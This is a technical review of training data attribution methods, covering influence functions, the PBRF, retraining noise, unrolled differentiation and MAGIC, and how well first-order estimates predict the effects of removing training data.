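*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) examines the linearization error for groups and shows that summing the members' scores is equivalent to scaling each member's own parameter change by the size of the group and taking the average. Two groups can have the same average even if one contains only weak examples and the other contains strong ones that cancel out.

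Half the variance of the members' scores measures what their average leaves out. Among random groups of 1% of the data, those with a larger variance tended to have larger squared errors relative to the PBRF. This held for logistic regression on dog and fish images, an MLP on MNIST and a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10.

To reduce the error, Choi and colleagues divide the group into two clusters of examples with similar gradients and compute the standard parameter change for each. They then rescale the two changes by coefficients chosen to minimize an objective that accounts for the curvature of the deleted examples, which the linearized PBRF leaves in place. Minimizing this objective over all parameter changes would give a damped Newton step with the Gauss–Newton matrix, but limiting the search to two directions avoids solving another large linear system. In the damped five-point regression, a single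 coefficient is enough to move the estimate from −0.4 to the PBRF's −0.667.

They compared the estimates with the full nonlinear PBRF over 100 random groups and 100 test examples per model. The measure was $R^2$, which penalizes errors of scale. The first-order sum already ranked the groups accurately, and correcting it with one coefficient improved $R^2$ in all three models. A second coefficient raised the median further:

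| Model | Share deleted | One coefficient | Two coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, dogs and fish | 30% | 0.891 | 0.945 |
| MLP, MNIST | 10% | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.965 | 0.975 |

This is good evidence that a correction for curvature can reduce the linearization error in a deep network. But the reference was the PBRF at the same damping, so the results don't show that the corrected estimates are any closer to retraining. In Bae and colleagues' single-deletion experiments with a ResNet, the three gaps that the correction cannot affect were by far the largest.

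### Whether the PBRF is what users want to know

People who ask how a model would behave without certain data usually mean a model that was never trained on that data. The PBRF instead describes a small adjustment to the existing model that keeps its other predictions nearly the same. A high correlation with the PBRF therefore does little to help a company estimate what it would lose by training its next model without a licensed dataset.

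Bae and colleagues reply that the usual applications of influence functions do not depend on exact retraining. To test this, they took a tenth of MNIST, gave random labels to 10% of the images and trained an MLP. They ranked the images by self-influence, the effect of each training example on its own loss. The top 20% by the PBRF contained over 80% of the mislabeled images, compared with about 20% for a random selection of the same size. Ranking by the influence estimates worked similarly well.

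The experiment supports the reply for this use, but the test is easy. A mislabeled image usually has a high loss and a large gradient, so sorting by training loss might have found many of the same images. Bae and colleagues compared the two rankings only with random selection.

For some purposes, the PBRF may be closer than retraining to what the user wants. Dixon and colleagues use influence scores to choose examples for steering a language model toward a concept. They want examples that strengthen the concept while changing the model's existing behavior as little as possible, which is roughly what the PBRF measures. Someone debugging a partly trained network would also not want to attribute the effects of further training to an example.

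The damping penalty is harder to defend on these grounds. People generally choose the damping to make the solver work, and each value defines a different PBRF. In the two-parameter example, damping of 0.001 ranks B first and damping of 0.01 ranks A first, and each ranking agrees perfectly with the PBRF at its own damping. Agreement with the PBRF can therefore validate a solver or a linear approximation, but not a choice of damping. Wang and colleagues' scores of 0.5 to 0.6 are better evidence that damped estimates help predict removal effects, because they come from comparisons with models retrained on different data.

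## Retraining as the reference: randomness, diverging runs and competing definitions

A single retrained model is a poor reference for checking an influence estimate. Training starts from random parameters and visits the data in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. On a given test example, these models can differ by more than the effect of deleting one training example, which may have happened in Basu and colleagues' ImageNet experiment.

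### How many runs it takes to see one deletion

Suppose, for example, that the loss on a test image varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that deleting a certain training example raises the average loss by 0.005. If we train one model with the example and one without, the model trained without it has the higher loss only 53% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, we need about 1,570 runs with the example and 1,570 without.

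The number of runs needed grows with the square of the ratio of noise to effect. Each side would need 16 runs for an effect as large as the noise and about 157,000 for an effect a hundredth that size.

Ranking deletions takes fewer runs, because we compare them all with the same original model, whose noise shifts every measured effect equally. Suppose the true effects of different deletions also have a spread of 0.005. A flawless estimate would have a Pearson correlation of only 0.10 with the results of single retrainings. Averaging 100 runs per deletion would raise the correlation to 0.71. Raising it to 0.90 would take about 430 runs per deletion, or 43,000 trained models for 100 deletions.

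*Distributional Training Data Attribution* found a similar pattern in a small network that predicts concrete strength. The correlation between predicted and actual leave-one-out effects was close to zero with one run per deletion and approached 0.9 with hundreds of runs, even though the runs with and without each example used unrelated random seeds.

K and Søgaard's results for digit classifiers also suggest that noise severely limits how well an estimate of the average effect can match the results from a single network. Their leave-one-out effects had a correlation of 0.043 between networks with different initializations. If each network's effects were a shared average plus independent noise, a perfect estimate of that average would have a correlation of only 0.21 (the square root of 0.043) with the results from either network.

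Giving both runs the same initialization and batch order, as Ilyas and Engstrom do in *MAGIC* (2025), reduces the noise. The measured effect is then specific to that seed and may not hold for another. Even with the same seed, a small difference between the runs can grow as training continues.

### Five assumptions behind the estimate

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) examine five assumptions that influence estimates rely on and argue that we can work around all but the last.

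1. **The loss is convex.** The usual derivation needs convexity to make the new minimum unique. Schioppa and colleagues prove that an invertible Hessian is enough. If the trained parameters are at a strict local minimum, a slightly reweighted loss has a local minimum nearby, and the influence formula gives the rate at which it moves.
2. **The Hessian is invertible.** Their ResNet had an eigenvalue of about −5, while its regularization was only 0.0001. Their remedy is to keep the directions with the largest absolute curvature and hold the parameters fixed along the others.
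3. **The path of training does not matter.** Retraining may never reach the nearby minimum, so an estimate of its result has to take the training steps into account.
4. **The effects of separate steps simply add up.** TracIn's sum over checkpoints makes this assumption. But a change at one step alters the gradients at all later steps, and Schioppa and colleagues derive the missing term.
5. **The change in parameters stays proportional to the change in weight.** This is the assumption they consider a real obstacle, because the two runs can drift far apart.

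The first two remedies have limits. A nearby minimum is useful only if retraining ends there. Holding the flat directions fixed stabilizes the calculation but can lower agreement with retraining, as Wang and colleagues found.

### How a small difference grows

The missing term shows how two runs drift apart. Suppose we give example $z$ a little extra weight at every training step. Write $\theta'_t$ for the derivative of the parameters after $t$ steps with respect to that weight, $H_t$ for the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step $t$, and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate. Differentiating one step of stochastic gradient descent gives

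$$\theta'_{t+1}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,\theta'_t-\eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t),\qquad\theta'_0=0.$$

The last term is the direct effect of the extra weight at step $t$. The first term carries the earlier changes forward, and TracIn omits that term's dependence on curvature. Applying this recursion through a whole training run is called *unrolled differentiation*.

How the derivative then evolves depends on the sign of the curvature. Along a direction with constant positive curvature $\lambda$ and constant gradient $g$, it settles at $-g/\lambda$, the influence function, if the learning rate is small enough. Along a flat direction, it grows in proportion to the number of steps. With a curvature of −1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the existing derivative by 1.1, so it grows 117-fold after 50 steps, even without the gradient's new contribution at each step.

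Schioppa and colleagues bound the distance between the two runs after $T$ steps:

$$\|\theta_T(\varepsilon)-\theta_T(0)\|\le C\,\varepsilon\,S\,\big(1+e^{2AS}\big),\qquad S=\sum_{t<T}\eta_t.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the extra weight, $C$ limits how much that weight changes the gradient, and $A$ limits the slope and curvature of the loss. The paper takes the exponential growth to mean that a first-order expansion eventually fails.

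The bound alone does not establish this. For any fixed training length, it is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so a first-order estimate can still work if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The bound also ignores the sign of the curvature, so it grows exponentially even for a convex quadratic loss, where the two runs would settle a fixed distance apart.

Their experiments are stronger evidence. They fine-tuned BERT to classify the sentiment of sentences from the SST-2 dataset, and trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Starting from a partly trained network, they continued training with and without extra weight on 16 training examples, using the same batches and random numbers in both runs. In both networks, the distance between the runs grew exponentially with the total learning rate $S$, quickly at first and then more slowly.

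For BERT, the growth rate in the slower phase depended on how much extra weight the examples received. If the response were purely first-order, doubling the weight would double the distance at every step and leave the growth rate unchanged, so its dependence on the weight suggests that higher-order effects mattered.

Schioppa and colleagues then tested how long influence scores stay accurate. They computed the scores at one checkpoint for 32 training examples and 16 test examples. For each training example, they continued training while subtracting one hundredth of its loss at every step, and compared the resulting test losses with those from an unmodified run.

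For BERT, the correlation between the scores and the changes in test loss was high after a few steps, then quickly fell to around zero. For the ResNet, the TracIn correlation peaked at about 0.3 and faded more slowly. The same fading occurred in T5, another language model, and in a vision transformer. Random batch order can't explain the fading, since the compared runs used the same batches.

But the reweighting was much larger than a deletion. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so if the batch loss is an average, each image has an average weight of 1/50,000 per step. Subtracting 1/100 removes 500 times that weight. The image's total weight becomes negative, so training pushes the network to misclassify it. An ordinary deletion would probably make the runs diverge more slowly.

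### Correcting errors with a few training steps

Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence scores can predict the effects of brief further training, and they tested a use that requires only such short-term predictions. For each misclassified test example, they took the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong prediction and gave them the test example's correct label. They then fine-tuned the network on these examples for at most 50 steps.

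On BERT, this corrected far more errors than relabeling random training examples that had the wrongly predicted label. On the ResNet, it raised the success rate by only 2% on average and needed 6% fewer steps. Fine-tuning on the examples that most opposed the wrong prediction, with their labels unchanged, worked on BERT but not on the ResNet, where only 54% of those examples had the label that the test image needed.

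Most of the original training labels were correct, so the relabeling deliberately made them wrong. A smaller test was closer to real debugging. From a noisy dataset of Wikipedia comments, Schioppa and colleagues collected 14 misclassified comments and paired each with an influential training comment that had the wrong label. Training on the paired comment with its label corrected fixed the prediction in three steps on average, compared with 5.1 steps when they shuffled the pairs. It also left more of the other predictions unchanged (98.1% against 96.3%). A test with 14 pairs is only a demonstration, but it shows that influence scores can have a practical use even when they can't predict the outcome of full retraining.

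### The distribution of outcomes as the target

If every training run is a random draw, we can define an example's influence as how deleting it changes the distribution of trained models, rather than a single model. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* uses this definition. We can compare the distributions of an output with and without the example by their means, their variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The LDS with averaged seeds already measures changes in the mean.

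The choice of comparison affects which data look important. In one test, researchers removed 20 random subsets one at a time, each a tenth of the data, and trained 50 models without each subset. They compared the two subsets that most changed the mean with the two that most changed the variance. The overlap was 8% for the concrete data and 11% for MNIST, about what chance would give. The examples to look for therefore depend on whether the goal is more consistent results across training runs or a lower average loss.

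To predict the new distribution, one trains many models on the full data and shifts each by its own estimated response to the deletion. The response can come from unrolled differentiation or from an influence function, and the paper's main theorem connects the two. As training continues, the unrolled derivative converges to the influence function at the local minimum that the run approaches, plus a part in the directions with zero curvature. (In this theorem, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse Hessian and inverts only the nonzero curvatures.)

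The proof does not require convexity or a unique minimum. It does require several other conditions:

- The Hessian and the gradient of the deleted example's loss are bounded and do not change too abruptly.
- The learning rates shrink toward zero. Their sum is infinite, but the sum of their squares is finite.
- Both the parameters and their derivatives stay bounded during training.
- At the local minima, the example's gradient has no component in the flat directions.
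- The nonzero curvatures at those minima all exceed some fixed positive number.
- Near the minima, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges fast enough.

The assumption of bounded derivatives rules out the unlimited growth that Schioppa and colleagues worry about. The gap between zero and nonzero curvature is also doubtful in deep networks, where most eigenvalues cluster near zero. Convergence along directions with very low curvature may take longer than networks are trained in practice.

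The theorem and the fading experiments are compatible. Negative curvature can amplify a difference early in training, and positive curvature near a minimum can later shrink it. But the theorem concerns the derivative, which describes an infinitely small change in an example's weight. Deleting the whole example may send the run to a different minimum before the difference can shrink.

In the empirical check, which again used the concrete data, the changes predicted by influence functions and by unrolled differentiation had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. Smaller learning rates gave closer agreement. The gradient of the output had almost no component in the flat directions, so the part that influence functions leave out barely affected these predictions.

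Influence functions agreed well with retraining on individual predictions but were less successful at predicting changes in variance. On MNIST, they identified examples whose removal made an output vary less between runs, and retraining confirmed this. But in the wider comparison on random subsets, only unrolled differentiation predicted changes in variance well.

The paper also derives the same formula by assuming that trained models follow a Boltzmann distribution, where parameters with lower loss are more probable. As this distribution concentrates on the global minima, shifting each model by its influence function matches the reweighted distribution better than any other small, smooth shift. This result requires, among other conditions, that the deleted example has the same loss at every global minimum.

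### Further training from the final model

People who download a model often can't retrain it because they don't have the original training procedure. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different reference for this case. It is the difference in output between continuing to train the final model with an example and without it, averaged over many random batch orders. The subtraction removes the effect of training for longer, much as Bae and colleagues' correction did.

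Wei and colleagues argue that further training is a better reference for gradient-based scores than retraining from scratch, and they cite doubts about retraining raised by Basu and colleagues and by Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023). But they leave open how long the further training should last. The length matters because movement along flat directions takes many steps, as it does in warm-start retraining. After a short run, deleting an example shifts the parameters roughly in proportion to its gradient, so the ranking of examples follows the plain dot product of the gradients. After a long run, the ranking approaches that of the influence function.

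In the earlier two-parameter example, the curvatures were 1 and 0.001. With a learning rate of 0.5, deleting example A has the larger effect for roughly the first 350 steps, as the dot product predicts. After that, deleting example B has the larger effect, as the influence function predicts.

Wei and colleagues compared several methods with further training averaged over 100 seeds. They used small fully connected networks on four tabular datasets, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and BERT on SST-2. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of scores and ignores their scale.

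The results broadly fit this pattern. Gradient dot products generally started with high similarity, which then decayed as training continued, although CIFAR-10 was an exception. Influence functions that used iterative solvers kept a steadier similarity, which sometimes rose, but they never matched the dot product's peak. (Wei and colleagues call the dot product "first-order", but only because it omits the Hessian.)

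All the methods did much worse on the image and text models than on tabular data. Averaging over more seeds raised the similarity in every setting, though sometimes only slightly. Noise therefore accounts for some of the disagreement, but a large gap remained for the bigger models even with 100 seeds.

### When exact rankings disagree

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that methods often disagree because they estimate different things. Defining influence requires choosing an output, a change to the training data, and a procedure that turns this change into a new model. Li and colleagues call a difference in any of these choices a *specification mismatch*. Approximation error is the gap that remains when the estimate and the reference share the same specification.

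They varied one choice at a time and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau (near 0 for unrelated rankings). Their main test used a regularized logistic regression on Fashion-MNIST, and a supplementary test used a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The *logit* in the table is the model's raw score for a class, and the *hard margin* is that score minus the highest score of any other class.

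| Rankings compared | Logistic regression | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Test loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Test loss and logit | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Deletion and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Deletion and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| One training step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| One training step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 0.058 |

The disagreement in the last row is most striking for logistic regression. The loss was convex with a unique minimum, and Li and colleagues trained the model almost exactly to it, so bad minima, random initialization and unfinished training can't explain the disagreement. A single step follows the example's gradient, while the inverse Hessian greatly enlarges the gradient's components in flat directions. The inverse-Hessian calculation included damping of 0.01, so it gives the exact first-order response only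 for the damped problem.

Li and colleagues also measured approximation error with the specification fixed. They compared undamped inverse-Hessian scores with the results of fully re-optimizing the logistic regression after adding weight to an example. Agreement fell as the extra weight rose from 0.00001 to 0.1. This error comes from keeping only the first term of the series, so higher-order terms could reduce it. But if the training loss is an average over the 20,000 examples, a weight of 0.1 is equivalent to adding 2,000 copies of one example, which is a much larger change than deleting one.

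The convolutional network's results for deletion and extra weight are harder to attribute to a specification mismatch. For small changes, deleting an example and adding weight to it should have nearly opposite effects, so the rankings should agree after a sign reversal. They did agree in the logistic regression, but in the network even the signs matched for only 5% to 11% of the examples.

Drift is a more likely explanation. If the network had not reached a minimum, re-optimizing it would change the test loss in the same direction whether one deleted the example or added weight to it. Reversing the sign of one result would then make the two look opposed. Subtracting the effect of further training on the unchanged data would test this.

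The choice of output also matters when influence is used to find mislabeled data. Li and colleagues gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, then ranked the training images by their influence on a trusted set of correctly labeled images to find the mislabeled ones. With TracIn, measuring influence on the trusted images' logit instead of their loss raised average precision from 0.349 to 0.602. Removing the top tenth of the ranked images and retraining improved test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points with the logit and 1.1 with the loss.

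With LiSSA, the same replacement lowered the average precision from 0.535 to 0.421. No single output worked best for every method. These results can help researchers choose a method for finding bad labels, but they don't show which method best predicts the effect of removing an individual example.

### Telling the failures apart

Influence estimates can agree poorly with retraining because the retraining results are noisy, because the estimates are wrong, or because the two measure different things. More training runs reduce the noise but don't address the other two causes.

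Some failures are plainly estimation errors. When Schioppa and colleagues used conjugate gradients to compute influence scores, the correlations stayed around zero throughout further training. The method assumes positive curvature, which their networks did not have. Switching to conjugate residuals, a similar solver without this requirement, gave scores with some predictive power. Anyone who had tried only the first solver might have blamed influence functions themselves. Poor curvature approximations and missing higher-order terms also cause estimation errors.

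Other disagreements would remain even if every calculation were exact. The same examples can rank differently depending on whether influence is measured after one training step or after full re-optimization, and on whether it is measured on a test loss or a logit. The gap between the PBRF and retraining from scratch would also remain. A more accurate solver can make such disagreements worse. For example, if the reference is a single training step, computing the inverse Hessian more precisely moves the estimate further from it.

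Fading influence may combine both kinds of failure. The scores describe the network at the starting checkpoint, while the reference depends on all the later batches and changes in curvature, so part of the fading could come from using a local score to predict a long run. Differentiating through every step of that run, with the same seed, would remove this mismatch, and any remaining gap would be due to truncation or numerical error.

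## Differentiating through training: is first-order truncation to blame?

An influence estimate for a deep network can be wrong because it keeps only the first term of the series, or because it miscalculates that term, for example by treating a long training run as a damped quadratic around the final parameters. We can separate these errors by differentiating the actual training run but still keeping only the first-order term. If the new estimates match the results of retraining, the missing higher-order terms were not the main problem.

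### Two steps by hand

Applying the recursion for unrolled differentiation from the previous section over all $T$ steps of gradient descent gives the first-order estimate of what removing $z$ does to the final parameters:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\frac{\eta_k}{n}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\,\nabla L(z,\theta_k).$$

Each term starts with the contribution of $z$ to step $k$, and the matrices propagate it through the later steps. When training uses batches of $B$ examples, $B$ replaces $n$ and the sum covers only the steps whose batch contains $z$.

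In the five-point regression, the average loss has curvature 1.6 and its minimum at a slope of 2. Starting from 0 with a learning rate of 0.25, two steps take the slope to 0.8 and then to 1.28. The gradient on the point $(2,6)$ is −12 at the start and −8.8 after one step. Each step multiplies earlier changes by $1-0.25\times1.6=0.6$, so the estimated effect of removing the point is

$$\frac{0.25}{5}\big(0.6\times(-12)+(-8.8)\big)=-0.8.$$

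Training for two steps without the point gives a slope of 0.36, so the true change is −0.92. The first-order estimate is −0.80, and the second-order term of −0.12 accounts for all of the difference. With a quadratic loss, the parameters after $T$ steps are a polynomial of degree $T$ in the data weight, so the first-order estimate is exact after one step. It misses 13% of the effect after two steps and half at the minimum, where the missed fraction equals the point's leverage.

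### SOURCE: a few averages instead of every step

Computing the exact sum requires the parameters and the Hessian at every step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* reports that, by 2024, researchers had applied exact unrolling only to models with up to about 300,000 parameters. The paper's method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient, average curvature and learning rate as constant within each one.

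For a segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, average Hessian $\bar H$ and average gradient $\bar g$ on the removed example, the sum becomes a geometric series with the approximate value

$$\frac1n\big(I-e^{-\eta K\bar H}\big)\bar H^{-1}\bar g.$$

Each later segment multiplies this by its own factor $e^{-\eta K\bar H}$, which erases changes along steep directions and keeps them along flat ones.

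Along a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the formula multiplies the gradient by $(1-e^{-\eta K\sigma})/\sigma$. This factor is close to $1/\sigma$ in steep directions, as in an ordinary influence function. In flat directions it is close to $\eta K$, the distance that training could have covered. Overall, the factor behaves much like $1/(\sigma+\mu)$ with $\mu=1/(\eta K)$. SOURCE with one segment is therefore roughly an influence function with damping determined by the training run. For example, 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 correspond to damping of 0.1.

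This gives a principled way to choose the damping. In the earlier two-parameter example, the ranking of A and B changed at damping of about 0.005, which corresponds to $\eta K=200$. Under actual further training with a learning rate of 0.5, the ranking changed after about 350 steps, or $\eta K=175$.

SOURCE used three segments and estimated the curvature with EK-FAC at six checkpoints, which takes about six times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function. The experiments compared it with influence functions, TRAK, TracIn and a measure of similarity between hidden representations, on tasks ranging from small regressions to GPT-2 with 120 million parameters. With scores from a single training run and half of the data removed, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task. When scores were averaged over ten runs, it still had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10.

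SOURCE's advantage was clearest where the assumptions of influence functions fail. In one test, it beat both influence functions and TracIn on networks trained for only three epochs on data with corrupted targets or labels. Influence functions did worse than TracIn there, although they had done better on networks trained close to convergence. SOURCE also beat influence functions on linear models that had not converged, so non-convexity can't be the whole explanation.

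Another test trained networks on one dataset and then on a second, to see how removing data from the first stage would change the final model. Influence functions can't separate the stages, so the comparison pooled the two datasets for them. SOURCE scores from a single run typically beat the other methods' scores averaged over ten runs.

SOURCE is a first-order method, so these gains came from a better description of the training run, not from higher-order terms. We can't tell from the experiments how much of the remaining error is due to truncation, because SOURCE still approximates the derivative.

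When a single example was removed, every method's correlation with retraining dropped sharply. If truncation were the main problem, accuracy should have improved, because the omitted terms shrink faster than the first-order term as the removal gets smaller. Noise between training runs is a better explanation, because it stays the same while the effect of the removal shrinks.

### MAGIC: the exact derivative of one run

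*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) eliminates the noise by fixing the initialization, the order of the data and every other random choice, and retraining with the same choices after each removal. The output is then a deterministic function of the data weights. *MAGIC* also eliminates the approximation by computing this function's first derivative exactly, apart from rounding.

The calculation runs backward through training:

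1. Compute the gradient of the test loss at the final parameters.
2. Go back one step. For each example in that step's batch, calculate how a small change in its weight would have changed the test loss through that step.
3. Use the chain rule to convert the gradient with respect to the parameters after the step into the gradient with respect to the parameters before it.
4. Repeat to the start of training, then add up each example's contributions.

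One backward pass scores every training example for one test output. For the Adam optimizer, which keeps running averages of the gradients and their squares, the calculation tracks those averages as well as the parameters.

Going backward requires the state of training at every step, which is far too much to store. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) solves this with an algorithm called REPLAY, which splits the run into $k$ segments and saves only the state at the start of each. To go backward through the last segment, it reruns that segment, splits it into $k$ smaller ones, and repeats the process until the states it needs fit in memory. Because training is deterministic, each rerun reproduces the original states. For 10,000 steps and $k=10$, REPLAY stores on the order of 40 states instead of 10,000 and carries out the equivalent of five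 training runs.

Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC with TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions on three models: a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions. When they removed random sets of 1% of the training data, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, where the existing methods reached 0.25. On Gemma-2B, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than chance.

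The predicted losses were also close to the true ones in absolute terms. The TRAK and EK-FAC scores had the wrong order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to plot them on the same axes.

All three methods are first-order and were tested on the same models and the same removals, so truncation can't explain why TRAK and EK-FAC did so badly here. Not all of their gap to MAGIC comes from errors in their derivatives, though, because they are better suited to predicting the average effect over many training runs, and the reference was one run with a fixed seed. Training noise limits how well any prediction of the average can match a single run. MAGIC can exceed that limit because it also predicts the part of the effect specific to that seed.

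The estimates became less accurate as the share of removed data rose from 1% to 20%. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute this to curvature in the data weights, which a first-order estimate omits. Since the LDS ignores overall scale, the omitted terms must have differed between random sets of the same size by enough to change the sets' ranking.

For each test example, MAGIC takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model. On CIFAR-10, this is 15 minutes per test image on one A100 GPU. TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times longer for a single test image, but their computation hardly grows with the number of test images, while scoring all 10,000 test images with MAGIC would take about 2,500 GPU-hours.

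### Smooth training and what it assumes

MAGIC doesn't work with every training recipe. When Engstrom and colleagues differentiated through standard training, the derivatives were often infinite and generally unhelpful. A tiny change in the data could change them completely.

They measure this with three training runs: one on the original data, one with a small change to the data and one with twice that change. For each parameter, they check whether the first and second halves of the change moved it in the same direction. They then average the agreement, giving more weight to parameters that moved further. A score of 1 means every parameter kept moving in its initial direction.

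For a ResNet-9, placing batch normalization before the activation functions and scaling down the network's output were both crucial for making training smooth. Width and batch size also mattered. The smoothest versions lost only a little accuracy. MAGIC's CIFAR-10 experiment used a network 2.5 times as wide as the standard design, an output scale of 0.04 and batches of 1,000 images. If no smooth recipe is available, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and using the result as the initialization, but the scores then leave out the data used in those steps.

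When a network's response is smooth, its first derivative changes slowly as the data weights change. Its second derivatives are therefore small, and a first-order estimate has little truncation error. By choosing a smooth training recipe, Ilyas and Engstrom limited this error in advance. Their results show that one can train a useful deep network for which a first-order estimate is enough, at least for small random removals, but not that truncation is harmless in networks trained the usual way. Smooth training was not enough by itself, since TRAK and EK-FAC failed on the same smooth networks.

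### Errors that remain after matching the optimizer

The results are less favorable for ordinary training recipes. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, divide the errors of unrolled estimates into three groups: a formula that doesn't match how the model was trained, approximations within the formula, and numerical effects such as rounding. They measure the effect of removing one example from the batch at a single training step and continuing the rest of the run as before.

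The most important mismatch was the optimizer. Existing formulas assume plain stochastic gradient descent, but most current models are trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. AdamW divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been, so removing an example also changes the size of later updates. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW that includes this effect and compared both formulas with actual retraining. The table gives Spearman correlations for the highest and lowest learning rates they used.

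| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for AdamW | Formula for plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
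| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Matching the optimizer helped in every case, but it left a large error at high learning rates. Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the first-order expansion. The error was larger for examples removed early in training, because each later step added to it. When examples were removed very close to the end of training, the estimates ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate.

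They also derived a measure of the error that requires no retraining. It grows with the square of the estimated parameter change, as a missing second-order term should. Its Spearman correlation with the actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89 in the two MNIST networks. This is good evidence that truncation contributes to the error, and users could use the measure to decide which scores to distrust.

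The size of that contribution is less certain. Deng and colleagues count the whole gap between the estimated and true parameter changes as truncation error, which would include any error in the curvature. The method they built on replaces the Hessian with products of gradients, so some of the gap may come from that approximation. Their sweep over learning rates also kept the number of steps fixed, so a lower rate meant less training overall as well as smaller errors per step.

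Based on these results, they advise choosing training data by predicting each example's effect a few steps ahead, rather than its effect on the final model. A longer horizon captures more of the effect but lets more error build up. On MNIST, the best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001 and 25 steps at 0.0001.

### When the run is too long

Even the exact derivative can stop being useful. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to GPT-2-style models with 86 million and 152 million parameters. They trained the models from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic, and scored blocks of 512 tokens.

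Over the full run of the 86-million-parameter model, the calculation overflowed. The derivative grew by about 0.4% to 0.5% at each of the 30,518 steps back through training. Growth of 0.45% per step compounds to a factor of about $10^{59}$, while the largest value a 32-bit floating-point number can hold is about $3\times10^{38}$. Almost 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined, and the largest finite score was $5.5\times10^{30}$.

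Limiting the size of the derivative during the backward pass made all the scores finite but did not make them accurate. The LDS was 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Each test used only 12 removals, too few to distinguish these values from zero. The limit also changes the derivative, so these tests don't show how accurate scores from the exact derivative would have been.

Differentiating through shorter stretches of training worked much better. Lee and colleagues continued training the 152-million-parameter model for 100 steps from each of four checkpoints and differentiated only through those steps. They removed random sets of 1% of the blocks and repeated the same 100 steps. The median LDS was 0.99 at three of the checkpoints and 0.86 at the fourth, where the model had just begun to solve the held-out arithmetic problems.

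On the same removals, the plain dot product of the gradients at the starting checkpoint scored between −0.08 and 0.21 for two of the larger model's windows and four of the smaller model's, while MAGIC scored between 0.57 and 0.99. Tracking how the gradients and curvature change over the steps therefore mattered even in short windows.

For the smaller model, the results depended heavily on the length of the window and the number of blocks in each batch:

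| Steps | Blocks per batch | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 512 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| 100 | 128 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 256 | −0.08 |

Larger batches often came with fewer steps, so Lee and colleagues do not single out either as the main cause. But when the number of steps rises from 100 to 400 at a fixed batch size, accuracy disappears. Each retraining started from the same state and used the same data order, so random seeds are not the cause. The remaining explanations are truncation and numerical error.

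A fixed number of steps can't be the limit for every model. MAGIC's CIFAR-10 run lasted 600 steps (12 passes over 50,000 images in batches of 1,000) and still reached 0.96. The network, the optimizer and the large batches probably made that run smoother.

If truncation caused the failure of the longer windows, adding a second-order term would probably not fix it. Suppose the test loss responds to a change $\varepsilon$ in the data weights like $\sin(1000\,\varepsilon)$, which stays between −1 and 1. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the true value is −0.54. The first-order estimate is 10, the next nonzero term is −167, and the terms keep growing in magnitude until the ninth order, where they reach about 2,756. The series eventually converges, but every practical truncation is useless. Getting a useful estimate when the response is this rough requires a shorter window or a smoother training recipe.

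### How nearly the effects of examples add up

Another way to look for missing higher-order terms is to test whether adding up the effects of individual examples predicts the result of training on a subset, however those effects are estimated. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) tested this without derivatives. They trained hundreds of thousands of small image classifiers on random subsets of the data and recorded each model's hard margin on a test image. They then fitted a linear function that assigns one number to each training example and predicts the margin by adding up the numbers for the examples in the subset.

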